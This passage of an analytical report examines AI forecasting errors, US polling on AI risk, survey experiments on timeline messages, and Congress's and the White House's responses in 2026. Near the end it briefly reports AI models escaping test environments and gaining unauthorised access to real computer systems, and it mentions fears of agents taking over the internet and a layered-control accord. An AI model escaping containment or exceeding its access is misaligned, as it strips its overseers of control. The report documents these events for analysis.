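which gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The experts' medians were 10%, 20% and 60%. Up to 2030, then, the typical expert's answer is almost exactly what the historical rate gives for a solution by anyone, with or without a computer. The match could be a coincidence, and it does leave some room for AI. In November 2025, forecasters answering a question from isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, gave only a 38% chance that AI would solve the next one. Multiplying the two would have produced about 7% for 2030. The experts' 20% is what somebody would say who expected AI to help with every solution but not to make solutions come any faster.

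Starting from a base rate is good practice, but this one was weak because it rested on a single success. The forecasters' mistake was adjusting it too little. They knew that AI had just won Olympiad gold, which the 2022 participants had thought very unlikely. Those with low forecasts replied that the Olympiad was different because it tests known techniques over an afternoon, while people can spend whole careers on the prize problems. They wrote that such problems needed "truly out of the box thinking", which current AI could not do. These objections are specific and testable, and they also resemble what Clarke called a failure of imagination.

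None of this amounts to calling the idea absurd, but people seldom give absurdity as their reason for a forecast. Mayland came close to describing the heuristic when he explained how he guarded against it. The problems seemed extremely hard to him, but he knew that what is hard for people is sometimes easy for AI, so he tried not to let his own sense of difficulty lower his forecast too far. His final forecast for 2030 was twice the panel's median.

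Distrust of interested parties also kept some forecasts down. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that his company was close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. Forecasters with high forecasts treated this as strong evidence, while those with low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. One expert instead quoted Clay's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from anything serious on these problems. The press later identified DeepMind's target as Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI released its solution about 20 months after Hassabis spoke. Hassabis was nearly right, except about which company would do it, despite his commercial interest, and Clay's president was wrong despite having nothing to sell. This is only one case, and company leaders have made many other predictions.

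The people best placed to judge were surprised too. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026) reports that a month before the proof, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested that people and AI might together prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050. OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, on October 6. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that he had never expected to see even that proof in his lifetime, and that the full proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Since specialists were this surprised six weeks after such a strong hint, the difficulty of the question must account for a good part of the forecasting error.

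The evidence that strangeness caused most of the errors is mixed. If it had, the errors should have been largest where the prediction sounded strangest. Olympiad gold, which probably sounded strange in 2022, did receive the lowest probabilities in the tournament. But the AI Digest forecasters, who already accepted the strange conclusion, were off by almost half on company revenue, a very ordinary quantity. Difficulty alone does not explain everything either, because it should produce errors in both directions, and most of the large errors on AI capabilities were underestimates. Reluctance to extend a steep curve fits more of the evidence than absurdity bias does, because it would account for the revenue forecasts and the eight-hour dates as well as the benchmarks.

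Earlier surveys of AI researchers are now mainly of historical interest. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047.

### Two readings of the same progress

Individuals can revise their views much faster than a panel's average does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to say that models became more impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics did. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, 2026, a week before the Riemann proof, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away.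 AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published on November 27, a week after the proof, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. According to Epoch AI's account of his earlier views, he expected benchmark scores to rise no more slowly than other people did, but he thought the scores were a weaker guide to how close AI was to doing everything people do. For someone with that view, as for Narayanan and Kapoor, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it might not change Erdil's forecast much.

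Patel drew a different conclusion because he thinks that what happened to mathematics will happen to AI research, where many results are also easy to check. METR's finding that models do badly at judging and designing research is evidence against this, at least for now. The two men still disagree less than their dates suggest, because Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That is twice the probability Fermi gave to a chain reaction in 1939, and an official who agreed with Erdil would have little more than two years to prepare.

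## Surveys of what voters believe about AI

Most US voters do not reject a radical forecast about AI when a pollster describes one, which suggests that most do not dismiss such forecasts as absurd. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62% of registered voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on October 5, 2026 said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. Roughly the same share had said so in August 2025.

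Other polls from the same weeks had similar results. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28 and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Respondents preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it altogether. Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, but it would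 be hard to do that while slowing down unless China slowed down too.

### What people agree to when they say AI is dangerous

The size of these majorities depends heavily on the verb in the question. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether AI "could" get out of control, and somebody who sees a 1% chance of that can honestly say yes. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race, and 45% were not. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports the most demanding version. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument in May and June 2026, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

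Most American voters do not expect a catastrophe, but more than a quarter call one likely, so the public as a whole does not find the claim absurd. Respondents risk nothing by giving such answers, and some may use them to express dislike of technology companies, which would inflate the figures. However, people seldom express dislike by agreeing with something they find ridiculous.

It is less clear that the belief that AI could endanger humankind depends much on evidence. AI improved a great deal between August 2025 and October 2026, but the share who held this belief hardly changed. Voters may have got it from other sources, such as films. When the New York Times and Siena University asked opponents of data centres to explain their concerns in their own words, one mentioned the 1984 film *The Terminator*, according to Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026). So did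 a truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about the AP-NORC poll. Forty years of films have made rebellious machines familiar, which should make warnings about them sound less absurd. Films have not made duller forecasts familiar, such as one that most accountancy will disappear by 2030, so these may strike more people as far-fetched.

The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast seems to have grown, but partly because pollsters asked the question differently. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* puts it at 49% in 2023, and YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) puts it at 71% in May 2026. In the 2023 survey, 19% of respondents were uncertain, compared with almost none in the later surveys. Excluding uncertain respondents raises the 2023 figure to about 60%, so the real increase is probably closer to 10 points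 than 20.

"Too fast" is also a judgement about what people want, and a person can think AI is moving too fast while still underestimating its speed. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from March, came closer to the question of slow recognition by asking how the pace compared with people's expectations. According to TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*, 51% said it was faster than they had expected. About half of respondents had therefore underestimated the pace and since noticed, which is more than an account of stubborn disbelief would predict.

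### Other people's jobs

Americans are more certain that AI will take jobs than that it will kill people. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters called AI a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for foreign competition, 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration.

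People are much less worried about their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete. That is up seven points from a year earlier, but only about a third of the share who expect jobs to disappear in general. In the CBS poll, more workers thought AI would make their work easier than harder.

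The two beliefs can both be correct. If AI eliminated a tenth of all jobs, the 79% would be right, and so would most of the people who felt safe. But if the more radical forecasts are right, many who feel safe are mistaken. This is the closest the surveys come to showing disbelief, because people accept the general statement but not what it would mean for them.

### When people expect human-level AI

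In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how likely it was that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical human. The median answer, published in 2019, was a 54% chance by 2028. AI researchers in a slightly earlier survey had predicted a 50% chance by around 2061, so the public seemed to expect such machines some thirty years sooner than the experts did.

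*Public opinion on AI safety* reports even shorter timelines from the 2023 AIMS survey by the Sentience Institute, a non-profit research organisation. The median American expected AI to have "general intelligence" in two years, and human-level AI, sentient AI and superintelligence all to arrive in five.

Swedes who answered a similar set of questions in 2025 were far more doubtful. While 82.6% expected AI to bring medical breakthroughs, mostly within six to ten years, only 40.9% expected mass unemployment and 28.4% expected AGI, which they typically placed more than 20 years away. Members of the public surveyed alongside the LEAP expert panel also expected slower progress than the experts on most questions, the opposite of what Zhang and Dafoe found.

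Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences in belief between Swedes and Americans, or between people in 2018 and in 2025, who had seen very different systems. But much of it comes from differences in the questions.

One reason is that the surveys defined their terms differently. The researchers in the earlier survey were asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The public was asked about machines that do almost every task better than a typical person, a lower bar that should produce an earlier date. The AIMS survey used terms such as "general intelligence", which respondents could interpret as they liked, and somebody who thinks a chatbot is generally intelligent will expect general intelligence soon. The AIMS respondents gave identical median dates for human-level AI and superintelligence, which suggests that many of them did not distinguish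 between the two, though specialists consider them vastly different. LEAP's questions were about measurable things, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI, and people who expect superintelligence in the abstract may still find it hard to imagine their own office changing.

The form of the answer matters as much. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in 1999 that many people who say "50%" mean that they have no idea. Suppose 60 people out of 100 answer 50% for that reason and the other 40 answer 10%. The median is 50%, although everyone with an opinion thinks the event unlikely. A median close to 50%, like the one for 2028, may partly reflect how many people were guessing. A survey that asks whether something will happen at all, as the Swedish one did, gives such people no equivalent of "50%", and many may choose "unlikely" because the event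 sounds strange.

Another weakness of estimates in years is that the median depends on how researchers treat people who answer "never" or "already". In a poll by YouGov (2024), only 44% of Americans thought AI was likely to eventually become more intelligent than people, though some others thought it already was. That is hard to reconcile with the finding a year earlier that the typical American expected superintelligence in five years.

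Comparisons between the public and specialists are fairer when both groups answer the same question. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and the American public on when AI systems with subjective experience, meaning some form of inner life, will exist. The two groups gave similar probabilities for the same dates. Nobody has the kind of expertise on subjective experience that engineers have on benchmarks, so the agreement may not extend to capabilities. But it suggests that much of the thirty-year gap of 2018 came from the difference in wording.

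Campaigners and officials can therefore cite surveys to show either that the public already expects human-level AI soon or that it doesn't. These surveys don't show much about how a voter would react to being told a date for its arrival.

### Telling people a date

Zhang and the political scientist Anil Menon tested that reaction in a survey experiment. In March 2024 they recruited 2,440 American adults and randomly divided them into four groups, so that differences in the groups' answers could be attributed to what they had read. Three groups read that, according to experts, progress in machine learning and robotics would lead to AI that could take over many people's jobs, including those of nurses, teachers, programmers and legal clerks. One group was told this would happen by 2026, another by 2030 and the third by 2060. The fourth group read no forecast.

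Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for policies including limits on automation, money for retraining, and a universal basic income (a regular payment to every adult).

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reproduces the study's abstract, which says that shorter timelines generally increased neither concern about job loss nor support for any of these policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, those people were more concerned about technological unemployment than the fourth group, but their policy views were the same. *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the university's press release, reports that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about losing jobs. If people respond to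 danger when it seems close, that text should have had the smallest effect and the 2026 text the largest.

Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a forecast of imminent disruption. This is plausible, because a reader in March 2024 whose office had lost no jobs to AI could conclude that it would not replace everybody within two years, but could not check a forecast for 2060 that way. In Bayesian terms, an improbable date makes the reader trust the source less, which can cancel the effect of the alarming content. This would also be close to the absurdity heuristic, since the most radical version of the claim would have the least influence.

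But the experiment did not test how credible people found the forecasts, as Menon and Zhang acknowledge, so the explanation remains a guess. Chance is also a plausible explanation. If none of the texts had any effect and the three tests were independent, at least one result would still look statistically significant about 14% of the time. And a result that is significant for one text but not for another does not show that the two texts had different effects. All three may have raised worry slightly, with only one effect reaching significance, which would fit the combined result.

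The study was also small for the purpose, with around 610 people in each group. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, a study of that size would detect a true difference of eight points about four times in five, and a difference of three points less than one time in five. The lack of movement on policy therefore rules out a dramatic effect of being told an early date, but not a modest one.

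A third possibility is that many Americans already expected human-level AI within a few years, so the early dates were not news to them. That would explain the weak effect of 2026 and 2030, but not the result for 2060, a date that should have reassured such people. The 2060 result is odd on most accounts. A 40-year-old participant would be 76 by then and probably retired, so chance or worry about one's children seems a more likely explanation than a calculation about one's own career.

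People who were unmoved by the 2026 text also turned out to be right. Free Systems' May 2026 essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* found hardly any sign of AI in American employment figures. Being unmoved by a forecast is a failure to recognise progress only if the forecast was good, and this one did not separate what AI would be able to do from how employers would respond.

The result on policy matters more to anyone who hopes to speed up a government's response by publicising short timelines. Menon and Zhang group it with other research in which making a risk feel closer did not make people support measures against it. Someone can become more worried about unemployment and still oppose a basic income for the same reasons as before.

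### What political messages do

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) studied political speech to find out why parties said so little about a technology that voters expected to destroy jobs. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between October 10 and November 4, 2024.

Respondents knew very little, even though a correct answer could earn them half a dollar or half a euro. When asked to choose among three explanations of how systems such as ChatGPT work, 24% of those who later saw no political message correctly chose prediction techniques, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. About 12% knew roughly how many industrial robots their country has per 1,000 workers, and most guessed too high. Still, two-thirds thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and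 45% said they would sign a petition on the subject.

The researchers then showed some people one of three statements by a fictitious politician before asking about policy. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity, new jobs and support for the technology. The pessimistic one warned of fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two and said the future was uncertain. The table gives each statement's effect, in percentage points, relative to people who read none.

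| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

An experiment the size of Menon and Zhang's would often miss these shifts of a few points. The shifts in policy views had vanished when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people about two months later.

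Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue changes what people want but makes them less ready to act. The second claim is too broad, because only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign. A party that wanted to mobilise worried voters would use the pessimistic statement, which changed opinions the most but neither reduced nor increased willingness to sign.

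Battiston and colleagues base their explanation of why parties kept quiet on how people reacted to statements about AI. Pessimistic statements mostly moved optimists, and optimistic statements mostly moved pessimists, so both brought the public closer together. Populist parties therefore had little use for AI as an issue, since they look for issues that divide people. Battiston and colleagues argue that warnings about AI did not help mainstream parties either, because they did not increase demand for the redistribution the centre-left normally offers or for the centre-right's approach to regulation. Nobody knew who would win or lose in the long run, so no party knew which voters to court, and waiting was probably the sensible strategy.

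The argument about mainstream parties is the weakest part. In the researchers' own results, all three statements slightly raised support for redistribution, regulation and education. The increase for regulation was only borderline statistically significant, but the results still count against the claim that a party had nothing to gain. The argument about uncertainty is stronger, and it does not require politicians or voters to find anything absurd, because a party can believe that AI will change everything and still decline to predict whom it will hurt.

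Overall, 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% of the sample signed when given a link at the end of the survey, which may be the study's most telling result. Battiston and colleagues point out that 3% of Americans would still be 6.8 million signatures, but researchers will never show most Americans a petition.

### How AI ranks among voters' concerns

Polls about elections show the same gap between opinion and action. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% of voters thought extinction likely without putting AI in their top two, only about 2% did both. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely made AI a priority, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes these last figures imprecise, but believing extinction was likely seems to have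 made almost no difference to how people ranked the issue.

This is hard to explain as disbelief. Some respondents may not have meant what they said about extinction. Others may have meant it but thought they could do nothing about it, like the truck driver who told the Associated Press that he couldn't control where AI was going. Jain and his colleagues at The Argument think that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives.

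In September 2026, AI safety became front-page news as researchers warned of a threat to human survival and some company leaders called for a slowdown. Polls from before and after that month differ greatly in how much voters appeared to care.

| Poll (2026) | What people had to do | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April | Name the most important issue in their own words | At most 1% |
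| The Argument, May to June | Choose their top two issues | 6% |
| Times/Siena, September 8 to 13 | Give the most important issue for their vote | Under 1%, including data centres |
| Pew, published October 8 | Rate each of 16 issues | 44% "very important" |
| AP-NORC, October 8 to 12 | Say which issues were among the most important | 35% |

The Fox News figure comes from Free Systems and the Times/Siena figure from Infobae. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) report the October results.

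The autumn polls in the table show more concern about AI than the earlier ones, but they asked voters to rate issues one at a time. This format lets voters call every issue very important, and many say it of nearly all of them. In the Pew poll 84% said it of the economy, and AI came 11th of the 16 issues, just behind gun policy. In the AP-NORC poll 85% named the economy. The two questions that asked for a single issue, in April and in mid-September, gave almost identical results, although the warnings were already in the news by the second. None of these pollsters asked the same question before and after September, so the figures cannot show whether the month's events changed how voters ranked AI.

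Questions that ask voters to name a single issue have the opposite fault, because they make almost every issue look unimportant. NDTV's *Trump, Iran, Economy* reports that when Pew let voters answer freely, government ethics came second to the economy with only 9%. It also mentions a September Emerson poll in which AI regulation was among the most important factors in people's votes, alongside the war with Iran and gas prices. People often say that AI matters when they see it on a list, but few think of it unprompted.

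Politicians have reason to watch the second kind of answer. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) describes a Quinnipiac poll from late September in which nearly three-quarters said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails for AI. "More likely" covers everything from a slight preference to a reason for changing parties, so the result doesn't show how many votes the issue would decide. If 1% of voters chose on the basis of AI, and all of them switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by only two points. Voters can favour guardrails in a poll without rewarding candidates for them in an election, much as they seem to have done with spending on flood protection.

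### Data centres and the parties

Voters do care about data centres, a part of AI they can see. In the Pew poll, 61% disliked political leaders who support building data centres near them, including 43% who disliked them a lot, while 8% liked them. Quinnipiac found that 72% would oppose a data centre in their community. After the November elections, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their communities. Voters could not choose AI as the country's top issue in CNN's poll, because the only options listed in Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* were the economy, democracy, crime, foreign policy, healthcare and immigration.

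This supports the view that people respond to what is visible, but here they are responding to a building. In the Times/Siena poll, almost a third of those who opposed data centres cited climate change, the most common reason, and about 18% cited a general distrust of AI. Free Systems mentions the argument that the opposition is mostly a dislike of large construction projects nearby. A voter can oppose a data centre because of noise and electricity bills while believing that AI is a passing fad, so these figures are poor evidence that voters have recognised how fast AI is progressing.

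The parties had not fully divided over AI by the autumn. In the Times/Siena poll, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on the subject and 40% trusted Democrats more, while in the September AP-NORC poll 39% trusted neither. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans favoured stricter regulation. But a gap was opening between the parties' supporters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. In the Pew poll, 54% of Democratic voters and 34% of Republican voters called AI very important to their vote. If that gap widens, AI will become more like the Danish dispute over public and private services, in which councillors misread figures that went against their side.

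### What might make voters care

Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls taken before the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights, showed that ending it was unpopular, but how much this would hurt Republicans became clear only after the ruling. Opinion on AI might change as abruptly. One of his colleagues worried that it would take a crisis to change it.

Free Systems predicts more precisely that a real backlash will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people widely blame AI. The essay admits that the threshold is arbitrary, but bases it on estimates that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each additional point of unemployment. At that rate, a two-point rise would have been enough to change the result in 2024. But these estimates come from ordinary recessions, and AI might destroy jobs while the economy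 grows.

Either trigger would solve the salience problem late. Employers have to adopt a system before it can raise unemployment, statisticians need months to be sure of the rise, and the public then has to agree on the cause. If all that takes two years and METR's slower doubling time of seven months holds, voters would start to demand action when AI's time horizon was already about 11 times that of the systems that first put people out of work.

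## What officials said and did, 2023 to 2026

In September 2026, before AI had visibly raised unemployment, American politicians began arguing in public about whether it might kill everyone. Years earlier, two writers had made conflicting predictions about how people would react to such warnings.

### Two predictions made in advance

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, predicted that nothing short of a working AGI would make it socially safe to act as though AGI were near. He cited the experiment in which people with calm companions rarely reported smoke. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false, yet people who ignore smoke will leave when an alarm rings. He attributed this to common knowledge, since everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm and so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

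Yudkowsky saw no equivalent for AI, because people can always dispute what an advance means. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned a little about progress in AI, but mostly that a machine can play chess well without general intelligence. Experts also had not agreed on a sign to look for. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom thought AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One chose a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where the best score was then 50% to 60%. Within months, a new method reached about 70%.

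Yudkowsky also proposed a "law of continued failure", which says that an institution that handles a problem very badly will not handle it well after the next warning, because a competent institution would not have made the earlier mistakes. He expected that if a general panic ever occurred, a Hollywood film would set it off and it would focus on trivial dangers. One reader replied that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood, so people might need practice rather than a clearer signal.

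Stefan Schubert was more optimistic in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). He used "sleepwalk bias" to mean the tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster. His examples include Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do nothing to prevent a revolution, and the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. He suggested that the bias arises because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and because people confuse forecasts with warnings, which describe what will happen if nobody acts. A confident forecast of disaster may also spur people to prevent it, which would make the forecast wrong.

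Schubert offered this as one reason to be less pessimistic, though other reasons might outweigh it. A reader replied with examples of disasters that people did sleepwalk into, including the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis. Nobody in the discussion had counted a representative set of warnings, so the examples on either side cannot show whether the bias exists.

Both predictions could come true, since governments can act on a danger while disagreeing about how serious it is. The predictions differ most on how much a public warning will achieve.

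### What officials knew

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Same, Democrats only | 75% | 84% |
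| Same, Republicans only | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

These are large changes for one year, and support for regulation rose in both parties. The surveys cannot show that ChatGPT caused the changes, but the changes fit poorly with the idea that officials ignore new technology until it has caused harm. Across both years, 48% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their community by 2050, and only 17% expected it to increase the number.

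Just over half of the same officials said they were not well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. The spread of data centres has probably proved some of that 57% wrong.

National politicians have more staff and briefings, but many have little direct experience of AI. In *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026), more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they rarely or never used AI, including the chairs of the Senate's Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees. Two dozen is only about 4% of voting members of Congress and governors, and the reporters did not take a random sample, so the replies do not show how common this is. Age does not fully explain the low use. Three of the frequent users were in their seventies,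 and one of them, Representative Don Beyer, had gone back to university for a master's degree in machine learning. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who is 54, said in late 2025 that he didn't think he had ever used AI.

Some members of Congress saw no problem. Senator Tim Kaine said he had read a lot about AI and trusted his own judgment more than the technology's. Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, replied through a spokesperson that nobody has to take heroin to know the government should regulate it.

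Pallone has a point, because legislators routinely write rules for reactors and medicines they have never used. But experience matters more for noticing change than for writing rules. Someone who never uses AI depends on other people to say how fast it is improving, and occasional use can be worse than none. The only AI tool Kaine was familiar with summarised email chains and often got them wrong. A senator who judged AI by that tool would know less about its progress than one who had never used AI but had read METR's figures.

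Lack of experience with AI can make officials more alarmed about it as well as less. Pallone, who did not use AI, called it dangerous, and an anonymous Republican senator thought that colleagues' inexperience had given them a knee-jerk dislike of it.

### The technical office that Congress closed

Members of Congress who do not follow AI can rely on their staff, if the staff know more. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that aides come to him whose only instruction is that their boss wants to do something on AI.

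Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to provide it with technical advice. A board of 12 legislators, balanced between the parties, oversaw the office, which produced about 750 reports. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) recounts how Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, shut the office in 1995, when it cost $22 million a year. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team to take over some of the work. The team has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls the team "better than nothing".

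Companies fill much of the gap. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, though not all of that concerned AI. Moran cites a count showing that six of the largest technology companies have one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or roughly 350 people. Their briefings may be accurate, but an official has the same reason to discount them as the investor had to discount de Forest's predictions about radio.

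A new office could help members notice changes in AI, and perhaps believe what they imply, since both parties would oversee it. Germany kept its equivalent, and the German parliament had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT appeared. But at METR's faster doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons triple in six months, so a study that took that long would be out of date by the time it arrived. An office would have to publish short updates every few weeks, which is not how the old one did its best-known work. It also couldn't make members rank AI above other problems. According to Kosar, Congress could already pay for more advice, but voters tend to think it has too many staff.

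### September 2026

Legislators had been introducing AI bills for years by then. Members of Congress introduced 88 AI-related bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023, according to Hatz and colleagues. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, of which 14 became law. Transformer counted 1,346 state bills in 2026, though the two sources may define an AI bill differently.

Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023. Donald Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025 and did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained about the pace of politics in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day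 to say hello to another tree.

Other warnings came that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said developers might have to slow down voluntarily. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

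On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports. The next day Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed his concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

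On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling on companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's systems, on the same terms as employees. Within hours, Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said they agreed.

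Researchers had resigned over safety before, and both companies had already disclosed the escapes, but The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* traces the alarm in Washington to Coxon. His posts came closer to a fire alarm than anything before them, because every politician who read them could be sure that the others had too. Amodei's essay then made the subject more respectable, because the head of a leading company was calling for the whole industry, including his own firm, to slow down.

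Members of Congress returned from their summer recess on September 14, and the House had four working days left before the election campaign. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, wanted a special session on AI, while Speaker Johnson, a fellow Republican, warned against emergency action. Sanders wanted a ban, and some Democrats preferred safety reviews or mandatory reporting of catastrophic risks. One bill with supporters in both parties would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, but neither it nor any of the other proposals was close to becoming law.

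Members heard the same warning within days of each other but had not agreed beforehand how to respond, so they proposed measures they already favoured.

### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

On September 14, Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Fifteen days later, he hosted the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House and signed an agreement with them on the safety of their models.

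The agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, covers Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended
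- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Johnson described it as a statement of principles. It has no penalties and leaves open who would choose the auditors and what standards they would apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The signatories did accept that governments might later turn the measures into law.

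Trump's language continued to soften. Reuters reported in early November that he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". The two remarks are consistent if he means guardrails that companies adopt themselves.

It is hard to tell whether the president had changed his mind about the danger. AI had become a political liability by September, polls showed large majorities in favour of more control, and his party faced midterm elections on November 3. He could have signed the accord to calm voters even if he still thought the danger was invented. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027.

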